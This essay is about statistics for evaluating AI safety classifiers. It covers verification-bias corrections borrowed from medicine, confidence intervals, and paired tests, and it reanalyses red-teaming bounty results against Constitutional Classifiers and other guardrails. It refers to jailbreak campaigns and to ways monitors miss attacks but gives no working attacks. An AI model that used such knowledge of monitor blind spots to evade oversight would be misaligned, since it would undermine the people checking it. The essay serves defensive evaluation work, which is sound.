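Among people who had a biopsy, the scan's sensitivity is 50/55, or 91%, and its specificity is 35/60, or 58%. But doctors biopsied only a tenth of the people with normal scans, so each of the five cancers found in that group represents ten. Scaling the normal and abnormal scan groups up to full size gives a sensitivity of 57% and a specificity of 91%, so the scan misses far more cancers and raises far fewer false alarms than the biopsied patients alone suggested.

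Begg and Greenes published this correction in 1983. For a classifier that flags *n*₁ inputs and passes *n*₀, where reviewers find that a share *h*₁ of the flagged inputs they check and a share *h*₀ of the unflagged inputs they check are attacks,

corrected detection rate = *n*₁*h*₁ / (*n*₁*h*₁ + *n*₀*h*₀).

The correction assumes that only the test result affects who gets checked. Suppose the 40 people with normal scans who had biopsies were chosen because they had worrying symptoms. Cancer would be more common among them than among the other 360, so the correction would overestimate the number of missed cancers. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011) point out in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* that researchers cannot test this assumption with their own data, because it depends on information they did not observe.

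Classifier evaluators can make the assumption true by reviewing a random sample of unflagged inputs. Doctors can rarely do that, since it would mean biopsies for people with no sign of disease. Reading an extra chat message causes no physical harm, though it may intrude on someone's privacy.

The correction can be just as large in real studies. Pavlou and colleagues cite a heart scan with a reported sensitivity of 98% and specificity of 13%. After correction, sensitivity fell to 65% and specificity rose to 67%. According to Cronin and Vickers, 13% of the study's 14,273 patients had the definitive test, but fewer than 2% of those with a negative scan did.

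### Different checks for flagged and unflagged inputs

Using a second, easier check for people with negative results can mislead, though it seems better than leaving them out. Pavlou and colleagues describe a study of lung scans for blood clots. Of 131 patients with normal or near-normal scans, 57 had angiography, the preferred reference standard. Among them, the scan's negative predictive value was 91%, which implies about five clots. The other 74 showed no sign of a clot during a year of follow-up, and counting them all as clear raises the figure to 96%. The investigators concluded that the true value lay between the two.

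De Groot and colleagues reanalysed a study of a simple bedside test for elbow fractures. Under the study's protocol, patients with a positive result were to have an X-ray, and those with a negative result were to get a follow-up telephone call after 7 to 10 days. However, 181 patients with a negative result had an X-ray anyway. When the researchers used these patients to correct the results, the negative predictive value fell below the 97% needed to rule out a fracture.

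The 1999 study of 218 test evaluations found a relative diagnostic odds ratio of 2.2 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.3) for differential verification. The 2006 study of 487 found 1.6 (0.9 to 2.9), which is compatible with no effect. The easier check may inflate estimates of accuracy by missing some of the same cases as the test. However, *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, a review of methods, describes the direction of the bias as variable.

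Neither study found a consistent effect of partial verification, with relative odds ratios of 1.0 (0.8 to 1.3) and 1.1 (0.7 to 1.7). This is weak reassurance, because the bias does not change the odds ratio when the test result alone decides who gets checked. In the cancer example, the odds ratio is (50 × 35)/(25 × 5), or 14, among people who had a biopsy, and it is also 14 after correction. Checking a tenth of the people with normal scans divides both counts in that row by ten, which leaves the odds ratio the same.

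Blocking prompts is enough to create differential verification, because a reviewer can read the model's answer to a prompt that got through, but a blocked prompt has no answer. If an attack counts only when it produces harmful content, reviewers have to guess whether a blocked prompt would have produced any. Evaluators could avoid this by running the filter in shadow mode, where it flags prompts without blocking them, or by replaying blocked prompts offline on the same model.

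A company might also have staff review the flagged exchanges and treat the rest as harmless unless someone complains. This resembles the telephone call in the elbow study, but it is a weaker check because a user who has just got a chatbot to write malware has no reason to report it, whereas a patient with a broken elbow will probably notice that it still hurts.

### Alerts, bounties and old filters

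If staff review only flagged traffic, they can estimate the positive predictive value, but they will find no misses, so any detection rate they calculate will be 100%.

Bug bounties, which pay people for ways past a filter, have the opposite problem, because every successful submission is a miss. Twelve payouts show that at least twelve attacks work, but not how many attacks the filter stopped or how many successful attacks went unreported. If staff had also confirmed 400 attacks among the filter's alerts, combining the two counts would give a "detection rate" of 97%, but that figure would mostly reflect how many people entered the bounty.

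A less obvious version of this problem occurs when a team builds its test set from attacks that an earlier filter caught. Suppose the old filter caught 60% of attacks, and its replacement detects 95% of those but only 30% of the ones the old filter missed. The replacement's true detection rate is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 30%, or 69%, but the team will measure 95% on its test set.

Even a test set made from a classifier's known misses does not show how people found them. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a guardrail that the security company Sangfor runs in production and retrains as new threats appear. They tested it on six of these threats, including jailbreaks written in classical Chinese and gambling advice presented as neutral analysis. Over six rounds of retraining, F1 rose from 0.22–0.84 to 0.96–0.99.

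The six test sets come mainly from real customer traffic, a clear advantage over public prompts. Sangfor's security staff learned of new jailbreak techniques from customer feedback, internal attack exercises, recent papers and security forums. They learned of new categories of harm mainly from customers, such as a bank that noticed gambling requests getting through. The company also automatically searches for conversations unlike the training data and alerts staff when at least 30 of them form a cluster.

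Ming and colleagues do not describe taking a random sample of the traffic that the guardrail passed. Their results therefore apply only to threats that somebody noticed or that formed a large, unusual cluster. A harmful request that looked like ordinary training data and drew no complaint would be in none of the test sets. The same limit applies to their report that the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats in two months, since the 15 include only threats that were discovered.

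The paper also doesn't make clear how individual cases got into the sets. Its appendix describes the harmful cases as ones the guardrail let through, and the benign cases as traffic it wrongly flagged, plus some that staff wrote. If so, the original guardrail should have detected almost none of the harmful cases, but it detected 42.6% of them in the gambling set and 97.4% in a set of role-play jailbreaks. Later retraining doesn't explain the role-play result, because the version in production when that threat surfaced had an F1 of 0.87 on the set, and a guardrail that missed every harmful case would have an F1 of zero. The sets must include other cases, and any detection rate measured on them depends heavily on the proportion of past hits to past misses. A flow diagram of the kind STARD requires would show where each case came from.

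### How social platforms estimate what they miss

Social media companies have had the same problem for longer. Facebook (2021) reported that, of the hate speech it removed, its systems had found over 97% before any user reported it, up from 23.6% when it began publishing the figure. It added that this rate does not show what the company is missing. The calculation leaves out posts that neither its systems nor its users noticed, so the 97% closely resembles a detection rate based on alerts.

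Facebook prefers to measure prevalence, which here means the share of content views that went to material breaking its rules. Facebook (2019) says it labels a sample of the content people saw, whether or not it had been flagged.

Prevalence can be used to calculate a detection rate, as Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) show in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*. Suppose a platform receives 10 million posts, and a random sample suggests that 0.2% of everything posted, or 20,000 posts, breaks the rules. If the platform correctly removed 15,000 of those, its detection rate is 75%.

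The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Wei and colleagues argue that these indicators should be the positive predictive value and the detection rate, because a system that removed nothing would be 99.8% accurate in the example above. When they wrote, they knew of only three companies that published prevalence: Facebook, YouTube and Snap.

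Even with a random sample, changes in labelling can change the results. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes this to changes in how it trains reviewers and organises their work. A detection rate based on that prevalence would have fallen by about a third even if the classifier had not changed.

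### One million exchanges

The method can give a very uncertain answer when applied to a chatbot. Suppose a classifier screens 1,000,000 exchanges and flags 1,000. Staff review all 1,000 and find 400 harmful. They also review a random 5,000 of the 999,000 unflagged exchanges and find one that is harmful.

Staff read only about one in 200 of the unflagged exchanges, so the one harmful exchange they found represents about 200. The corrected detection rate is 400/(400 + 200), or 67%, compared with 400/401, or 99.8%, without the correction. The false positive rate changes even more, from 600/5,599 (10.7%) among reviewed harmless exchanges to about 0.06% among all harmless exchanges.

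That 67% depends on a single exchange:

| Harmful exchanges found among the 5,000 | Estimated number missed | Corrected detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 200 | 67% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% |
| 3 | 599 | 40% |

One missed exchange in a sample of 5,000 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 1,100 missed exchanges for the whole month. Sampling error alone means the detection rate could be anywhere from roughly 26% to 99%.

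Cronin and Vickers found the same fragility in published medical studies. One study of a test for cervical cancer reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it found no false negatives among the women who had the definitive examination. They calculated that one false negative would have reduced this to 70%. In their simulations of screening studies with 5,000 people, of whom 10% had the definitive test, the corrected results were about as precise as those from a study of 100 people who all had the test. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, doesn't solve this, because if the data contain no false negatives, the resampled sets won't either.

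Each labelling error in the unflagged sample also counts 200 times. If reviewers wrongly labelled 0.1% of harmless exchanges as harmful, the corrected detection rate would drop to about 25%. At least two people should therefore check every exchange labelled harmful in that sample.

### Sampling more heavily where misses are likely

Reviewers would have to read about 250,000 randomly sampled exchanges to find 50 that the classifier missed. They can read fewer by sampling more heavily where misses are likely, such as among exchanges that scored just below the classifier's threshold, and then correcting for the uneven sampling.

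Pinterest does this every day for several kinds of prohibited content, as Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. The chance of drawing an item is proportional to

number of views × (risk score + a small constant).

Each sampled item then counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so an item five times as likely to be drawn gets a fifth of the weight. The constant gives even items with very low scores some chance of selection. Items too new to have a score get a typical one. The risk score affects only which items Pinterest samples. A language model labels them, with continuing checks against human judgment. If the score becomes less useful, the estimates become less precise but not biased.

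Dobi and colleagues also found that prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, which is further evidence against relying on reports to reveal what the classifier missed.

The classifier's own score is of little help in finding attacks that it confidently labels harmless. A second detector built differently may find some of them. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* covers a similar case in medicine. It applies the Begg and Greenes correction to a prostate study in which the results of three screening tests could determine who received the reference standard test.

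Suppose a second detector marks 9,000 of the 999,000 unflagged exchanges as suspicious. With the same budget of 5,000 labels, reviewers read a random 2,000 of these and a random 3,000 of the other 990,000. They find 40 harmful exchanges among the suspicious ones and none among the others. Scaling the 40 up to all 9,000 suspicious exchanges gives an estimated 180 harmful ones, so the corrected detection rate is 400/580, or 69%.

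| Unflagged exchanges reviewed | Harmful exchanges found | Corrected detection rate | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 at random | 1 | 67% | 26% to 99% |
| 2,000 suspicious and 3,000 others | 40 and 0 | 69% | 24% to 76% |
| 2,000 suspicious and 30,000 others | 40 and 0 | 69% | 54% to 76% |

The second detector lowers the top of the range from 99% to 76%, because the 40 harmful exchanges it finds are enough to show that the classifier misses a lot. It does not raise the bottom, because finding no harm in 3,000 exchanges is still compatible with a rate of about one in 1,000, which would mean 990 more misses in a group of 990,000. Only more labels from this group can rule that out, and the last row shows the effect of ten times as many labels.

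Stratifying still makes a good estimate more likely. If the classifier missed 200 exchanges and the second detector marked 180 of them, stratifying would cut the standard error of the estimated number missed from about 200 to about 85 with the same 5,000 labels. Wei and colleagues also found in simulations that stratifying by a trained classifier made estimates of the detection rate more efficient. But an evaluator who reads only the exchanges the second detector marked is assuming that it missed nothing.

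### An audit of 20,000 real conversations

Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, combined a second detector with a random sample to audit Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where several of them work. The target condition was talk of suicide or self-harm, so the figures don't apply to jailbreaks, though the same design would work for them.

The chatbot Ash has a classifier that detects signs of risk and shows the user a banner with crisis resources. The team drew 20,000 conversations at random and had an LLM judge read each one four times. Psychologists then reviewed the 344 conversations that the judge had flagged but the classifier had not, and confirmed 80 as misses. In 77 of those, the chatbot itself had offered crisis resources, so the system as a whole failed in three.

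These counts don't give the classifier's detection rate, because the 456 conversations that both the judge and the classifier flagged did not go through the same review. If all 456 involved genuine risk, the rate would be 456/536, or 85%. The random sample suggests that it was lower. Psychologists who could not see either detector's verdict read 600 of the 20,000 conversations and found six with genuine risk, which implies about 200 in the full set. If so, the classifier missed at least 80 of about 200 and detected at most about 60%. Because this estimate is based on only six cases, the rate could be as high as about 80%, and the sample gives no useful minimum.

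The team's headline figures are for the whole system. None of the 600 conversations was a failure, so the failure rate across all conversations is at most about 0.5%, at 95% confidence. But only about 1% of conversations involved any risk, so the system could fail in half of those and still be within that limit. The estimate of the judge's detection rate is also imprecise. The judge caught all six cases, which gives a 95% interval of 54% to 100%.

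Reviewers' time also limited the audit. In the first 10,000 conversations, psychologists reviewed anything the judge flagged in at least one of its four readings. This produced more false alarms than they could handle, so for the second 10,000 the team required at least three flags.

### When reviewers cannot read everything

The audit covered only users who had agreed to share their data for research, and Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that these users may differ from others. The difference could be much larger for jailbreaks, because people who intend to misuse a chatbot are unlikely to volunteer their conversations. The Begg and Greenes assumption then fails, because consent, which is probably related to harm, also determines which exchanges get checked.

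De Groot and colleagues recommend a sensitivity analysis in such cases, which means recalculating the result under different assumptions about what nobody could check. In the million-exchange example, suppose half the unflagged traffic comes from people who consented, and all 5,000 sampled exchanges come from that half. If harm is equally common in the other half, the detection rate is still 67%. If it is three times as common there, the classifier missed about 400 harmful exchanges and the rate is 50%. If it is ten times as common, the rate is 27%.

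Companies could reduce how much people need to read by having a language model label the sampled exchanges and pass on only the totals. People could check the model's work on exchanges from users who consented, though its error rates on those may not hold for everyone else. Companies can also sample traffic as it arrives instead of storing it first. Pinterest does this to save memory, giving each item a random number adjusted for its weight and keeping only the items with the lowest numbers. A chatbot company could use the same method to discard all the other exchanges immediately.

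Reviewers may be unable to read some traffic, for instance because a business customer's contract forbids anyone to read it. If they cannot read 30% of exchanges, the evaluator should report that the corrected detection rate describes only the other 70%.

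## How many examples are needed

Even a random sample with perfect labels gives only an estimate of a classifier's true error rates. *HiBayES* (2025), a paper on the statistics of AI evaluations, gives the example of a system that must reach some accuracy threshold before deployment. A score of 82% alone does not show whether the system's true accuracy meets the threshold or the score is only within the margin of error.

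### Two rates, two sample sizes

Evaluators estimate a classifier's detection rate from the attacks in a test set and its false positive rate from the benign inputs. If a test set of 1,000 prompts contains only 50 attacks, the estimated detection rate is based on 50 examples.

Clinical researchers plan each group separately. For an expected rate *p* and a 95% confidence interval that extends *d* on either side, the usual formula is

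*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*².

*Neonatal sepsis*, a study of a blood test for infection in newborns, aimed to estimate the test's sensitivity, expected to be 89%, to within 10 percentage points. That requires 38 infected babies. The study recruited 75 babies in total, so about half would have had to be infected to reach 38. The total sample needed for a single-gate study is the number of cases needed divided by the prevalence.

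The formula gives slightly too few cases when *p* is near 100%. *G6PD testing in support of treatment and elimination of malaria*, a guide to evaluating tests for an inherited enzyme deficiency, gives larger numbers:

| Expected detection rate | Cases for an interval 10 points wide, by the formula | Same width, from the guide | 6 points wide, from the guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 246 | 264 | 715 |
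| 90% | 139 | 158 | 417 |
| 95% | 73 | 94 | 238 |

Bujang (2023), in *An Elaboration on Sample Size Planning*, works through a study where both rates should be 90% and 40% of patients have the disease. Estimating sensitivity takes 395 patients and specificity 264, so the study needs 395. (A second example, with 70% prevalence, gives 135 and 1,304. Those figures seem to belong to other accuracy rates, because 158 cases and 158 non-cases would take 226 and 527 patients.)

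A confidence interval 10 percentage points wide is often good enough for a detection rate but useless for a false positive rate. An email filter that flags 0.2% of harmless messages produces twice as many false alarms as one that flags 0.1%. To know a false positive rate to within about half its own value, an evaluator needs enough benign inputs to produce about 15 false positives, which is roughly 1,500 inputs if the rate is 1% and 15,000 if it is 0.1%.

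The evaluator needs still more examples if a classifier has to meet a minimum on both rates. *A Seamless Design* explains that a confirmatory trial succeeds only if sensitivity and specificity each exceed their own minimum. If the test of each rate has an 80% chance of success, the chance that both succeed is only 64%. For the detection rate alone, the evaluator needs roughly 240 attacks to have an 80% chance of showing that a classifier with a true rate of 95% detects more than 90% of attacks.

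### Intervals near 0% and 100%

The sample-size formula comes from the textbook normal interval, *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is now the observed rate. It fails near 0% and 100%, where classifier makers hope their results will be. If a classifier detects ten of ten attacks, *p*(1 − *p*) is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. If it detects 19 of 20, the interval runs from 85% to 105%.

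Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the normal interval for evaluations with many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, agree that it works with thousands of examples, but their simulations show that it fails with fewer. With 100 examples, the 95% normal interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

That average covers true rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and the problem is much worse near the ends. A classifier that truly detects 99% of attacks will detect every attack in a random sample of 100 about 37% of the time. When it does, the interval shrinks to the single point 100% and misses the true rate, so a "95%" interval contains the true rate only about 63% of the time.

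Bootstrapping doesn't help estimate uncertainty when a sample contains no errors, as in the medical studies that found no false negatives. Young still used it in the test of ten guardrails and describes it as robust even for accuracy near 0 or 1.

Two better intervals are easy to compute. The Wilson interval, which *CogniLoad* (2025) uses for a reasoning benchmark, is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√((*p*(1 − *p*) + *z*²/4*n*)/*n*)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

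with *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence. The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its lower limit is the true rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one would occur 2.5% of the time. For ten detections out of ten, that means solving *L*¹⁰ = 0.025, which gives *L* = 69%. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval because Clopper-Pearson intervals tend to be wider than necessary. For a safety claim, I think the extra width is a reasonable price for a guarantee that the interval covers the true rate at least 95% of the time.

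| Result | Normal | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | One-sided 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 attacks detected | 100% to 100% | 72% to 100% | 69% to 100% | at least 74% |
| 60 of 60 attacks detected | 100% to 100% | 94% to 100% | 94% to 100% | at least 95% |
| 95 of 100 attacks detected | 90.7% to 99.3% | 88.8% to 97.8% | 88.7% to 98.4% | at least 89.8% |
| 0 of 3,000 benign inputs flagged | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.13% | 0% to 0.12% | at most 0.10% |

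The last column puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side, which suits claims such as "at least" or "at most". It also gives the rule of thumb that if an evaluator sees no errors in *n* examples, the true error rate is probably no higher than 3/*n*.

F1 needs a different method because it combines counts from both columns of the two-by-two table. Bowyer and colleagues generate thousands of tables that are plausible given the observed counts, compute F1 for each, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

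### Test sets of 116 items and categories of ten

The deepset dataset in Fomin's study of left-out datasets has an official test split of 116 items. Fomin's classifier got 93 of them right, an accuracy of 80.2% with a Wilson interval of 72% to 86%. When Fomin left the whole dataset out of training, accuracy was 77.7% on 546 deepset items. The gap of 2.5 points has a sampling error of about 8 points either way, assuming the two samples don't overlap, so the result is compatible with no gap. On safeguard, which has 2,060 test items, the gap was only 1.2 points but is better supported, with an interval of about 0.5 to 1.9 points.

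Both error rates also have to be estimated from the 116 items. Attacks make up 37% of the 546 items. If the test split has the same mix, it contains about 43 attacks and 73 benign inputs. A classifier that gets all of them right could still have a true detection rate of 92% or a false positive rate of 5%.

These intervals describe how the classifier would do on inputs similar to those in the benchmark. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST, February 2026) calls this generalized accuracy, as distinct from benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions in the test. If a classifier always gives the same answer to the same input, its benchmark accuracy on the 116 items is 80.2%, with no sampling error. But people who deploy a classifier care about attacks that aren't in the benchmark.

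Several of Young's categories of new prompts contain only ten prompts. If a guardrail detects eight of the ten, the Clopper-Pearson interval for its detection rate is 44% to 97%, and if it detects five, the interval is 19% to 81%. Young gives a margin of error of 8.2 points for all 145 new prompts, but the margins for single categories are several times wider.

Young reports error rates by category, pooled across guardrails. For subtle social engineering, the pooled error rate was 84.4%, which matches 76 errors in 90 verdicts (nine guardrails on ten prompts). Treating the 90 verdicts as independent gives an interval of 76% to 90%, which is too narrow because there are only ten prompts, and if one guardrail misclassifies a prompt, others are likely to as well.

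### Many prompts from one template

The same problem arises whenever test items come in groups. If a classifier misses one prompt built on a role-play template, it will probably miss others that use the template, so the hundredth variant adds little information. Prompts by the same red-teamer (someone paid or invited to attack a system to test it) also tend to resemble each other.

For groups of *m* items each, the design effect shows how much the grouping inflates the variance:

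design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *ρ* is the correlation between results in the same group. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent items that would give the same precision.

Fomin's version of InjecAgent, for example, has 1,054 inputs, but the benchmark has only 62 distinct attacks, so each appears about 17 times in different settings. If the correlation between results for the same attack were 0.5, the design effect would be 1 + 16 × 0.5, or 9, and the 1,054 inputs would be equivalent to about 117 independent ones. At a detection rate of 90%, the margin of error would grow from 1.8 to 5.4 percentage points. If every version of an attack gave the same result, the effective sample size would be 62.

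The correlation has to be estimated from data. Miller measured its effect on three benchmarks with Anthropic models, using clustered standard errors, which account for correlation within each group. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one, so the questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 maths problems in ten languages each, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. A jailbreak translated into ten languages is probably similar to MGSM, though the correlation may differ.

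According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing (2026) found that typical language model evaluations report standard errors that are 40 to 60% too small, so the correct ones would be 1.7 to 2.5 times as large. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for calculating confidence intervals, notes that the evaluation literature has largely reported scores without any error bar.

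Clustered standard errors are unreliable when there are few groups. Bowyer and colleagues found that, of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model of the groups gave correct coverage at every sample size. But a better formula can't fix the problem for an evaluator with five templates, who would do better to collect more templates than more variants of the same five.

Running the same prompt repeatedly doesn't replace new prompts. It helps only if the classifier's answers vary between runs, as they can when a guardrail generates its verdict as text. In one of Miller's examples, running each question twice instead of once cuts the variance by a third, but even unlimited runs cut it by only two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

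### Comparing two classifiers on the same inputs

Evaluators who want to know which of two classifiers is better can get more out of the same data by testing both on the same inputs. Some attacks are hard for both classifiers, and a paired comparison removes that shared difficulty. In an invented example, two classifiers each screen the same 500 attacks:

| | B detects | B misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
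| A detects | 435 | 25 | 460 |
| A misses | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 445 | 55 | 500 |

Classifier A detects 92% and B detects 89%. If the two rates came from separate sets of 500 attacks, a gap this large would arise by chance about 10% of the time. McNemar's test uses only the attacks on which the classifiers disagree. With *b* attacks that only A detects and *c* that only B detects,

χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*),

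which here is 15²/35, or 6.4. If the classifiers were equally good, a result this extreme would occur about 1% of the time.

The test requires the number of attacks that only A detected and the number that only B detected, as well as the two detection rates. If A alone had detected 55 attacks and B alone 40, the rates would still be 92% and 89%, but χ² would be only 2.4, which is weak evidence of a difference. When the classifiers disagree on very few attacks, evaluators should use exact binomial probabilities instead of χ². If they disagree on only five attacks and A detects all five, the two-sided *p*-value is still 0.06.

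Young compared the ten guardrails in pairs with McNemar's test. Because some of the 45 comparisons would look significant by chance, Young lowered the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0011. Qwen3Guard-8B, with 85.3% accuracy, beat every other guardrail at *p* < 0.001, including WildGuard-7B at 82.8%. That gap is about 36 of the 1,445 prompts, and it can reach *p* < 0.001 only if the two guardrails disagreed on no more than about 120 prompts. WildGuard would then have made at least four-fifths of the mistakes Qwen3Guard made, which seems high for models from different developers. Readers could check this if each pair's *b* and *c*, the numbers of prompts that only one of the two guardrails classified correctly, were published.

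Young's test also combines attacks and benign prompts, so a guardrail could score better by raising fewer false alarms while missing more attacks. It is better to test attacks and benign prompts separately. McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent, so evaluators whose prompts share templates need a clustered version, such as Miller's standard error for paired differences. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends paired and clustered comparisons to any number of models with a single regression.

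The number of attacks needed for a paired comparison depends on how often the classifiers disagree. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference, an evaluator would need about 600 attacks if the classifiers disagree on 7% of them, as in the table, and about 1,650 if they disagree on 19%. Miller's example, which uses different assumptions, requires 969 questions.

### Red-teaming Constitutional Classifiers++

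Evaluators can't pair results in the same way when human attackers adjust their prompts to each system. They can still count how often the attackers succeed, but successes may be so rare that even a very large test gives an imprecise answer. Cunningham and colleagues tested four systems for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

- The last-generation system had an input classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 3.5, and a smaller output classifier. It guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7.
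- The exchange classifier, also fine-tuned from Haiku 3.5, guarded Claude Opus 4.
- The two-stage cascade combined a small exchange classifier with a larger one, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. It also guarded Opus 4.
- The production-grade system used a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model it guarded. Exchanges that scored above a threshold went to a second classifier, and the system combined the two scores.

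Red-teamers tested each guarded model, trying to find a universal jailbreak for eight forbidden questions. The maximum bounty was between $25,000 and $35,000, depending on the campaign. The team called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions, with each answer earning at least half the rubric score of an unguarded model's answer.

The discovery rate is the number of vulnerabilities divided by the number of queries. The intervals below were calculated for this report from Cunningham and colleagues' published counts, using the exact Poisson method, which suits counts of rare events.

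| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Production-grade | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

Any rate between 10.0 and 20.5 per million lies within all four intervals. This overlap doesn't prove that the systems are equally robust, but direct comparisons are also inconclusive. If the last-generation and production-grade systems had the same true rate, the production-grade system would account for at most one of their 14 combined vulnerabilities about 15% of the time, because it received fewer queries.

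Anthropic's summary of the work, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, reports that the exchange classifier cut successful jailbreaking attempts by more than half. That claim is based on two vulnerabilities. Even if it were no better than the last generation, the exchange classifier would have had two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time.

The counts give some support to the claim that the newer designs are better as a group. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the old system, the old system would have had 13 or more of the 21 vulnerabilities about 4.5% of the time. I don't put much weight on this, because I chose the grouping after seeing the results. The counts also show that vulnerabilities were rare in all four systems. Even at the top of its interval, the production-grade system would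 have about one vulnerability per 36,000 queries.

The team would need roughly 900,000 queries against each system to have an 80% chance of confirming a fall from 18.7 to 5.1 per million. Even that number assumes the queries are independent, and they probably aren't, because one person may send thousands of variations on an idea, and several vulnerabilities may come from the same person or trick. The intervals are therefore probably too narrow.

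The test conditions also differed. The systems guarded three different models. Cunningham and colleagues don't think this substantially affects their comparison of the first two systems, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. For the last two systems, they replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions with grading rubrics, and no longer charged testers' queries against a limited credit. They also paid more for attacks that worked on every question and less for attacks that worked on only some. Better preparation would tend to raise the discovery rate, while free access might lower it by encouraging casual queries.

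The query counts depend on the classifier. To exclude people using the free access for other purposes, the team counted queries only from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused. A stricter classifier would put more users above that threshold, which would add queries to the total and lower the discovery rate even if it stopped no additional attacks.

The bounty results also apply only to the people who took part. No bounty hunter found a jailbreak that made the two-stage cascade answer every question in nearly as much detail as an unguarded model. But expert red-teamers outside the program found universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

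Guidance on error bars for safety classifier evaluations is scarce. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced draft guidance in January 2026 that covers how to analyze and report automated benchmarks. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, recommends power analysis to judge whether a benchmark has enough items, but excludes safeguard testing and red-teaming.

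Sample size is much less of a problem for the production-grade system's 0.05% flag rate in shadow mode, which was measured on Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. Even if that month had included only a million exchanges, the 95% interval would be about 0.046% to 0.055%. Anthropic's summary describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as a share of all queries, some of which may have been real attacks.

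The 87% drop in refusal rate also given in the summary is relative to the 0.38% reported for the original Constitutional Classifiers. The drop is about a third relative to the team's previous-generation system, which refused 0.073% of production traffic. The exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade had lower refusal rates than the production-grade system, at 0.038% and 0.036%.

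## Setting the threshold and reporting both error rates

A developer can lower a classifier's refusal rate by raising the threshold, without improving the classifier. The classifier then produces fewer false alarms but misses more attacks. A program that flags everything detects 100% of attacks. A detection rate therefore means little without the false positive rate of the same system at the same threshold.

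Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025), in *PromptShield*, ran PromptGuard, the predecessor of Meta's Prompt Guard 2, at three thresholds:

| Threshold | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22.8% | 2.9% |
| 0.999 | 17.0% | 1.8% |
| 0.99988 | 12.8% | 1.0% |

1.8% of the harmless inputs scored above 0.999, even though that score looks like near certainty. Readers can't tell how strict a detector is from its threshold alone, so a report needs to give both error rates.

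### Two results from two systems

The abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers* reports results from two different systems. Red-teamers found no universal jailbreak in more than 3,000 estimated hours against what the abstract calls an "early" system, while the "enhanced" one raised refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. A quick reader could easily miss the distinction.

The red-teamers attacked a prototype whose thresholds Sharma and colleagues had set for robustness. It refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, which Sharma and colleagues describe as impractically high. They measured the 0.38-point rise on a later system that guarded only against chemical-weapons questions, and they tested that system on machine-generated attacks. They also built a second version of the original system, covering all four kinds of weapon, and replayed a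 tenth of the red-teamers' prompts against it.

| System | Test | Attack result | Refusals on Claude.ai traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 183 active red-teamers, over 3,000 hours | No universal jailbreak | About 44% |
| Improved version, same subject | Replayed prompts from that test | Fewer successes than the prototype's 0.5% | About 1.74% |
| Chemical-weapons version | About 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks | 4.4% succeeded | 0.38 points more than without classifiers |
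| Public demonstration, February 2025 | 339 jailbreakers, about 3,700 hours | One universal jailbreak | Not given |

The prototype clearly did better than random refusal, since a program that refused 44% of everything at random would let through 56% of attacks. But its record against human attackers can't be credited to the later systems. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the replayed prompts are a weaker test because the attackers wrote them to beat the prototype.

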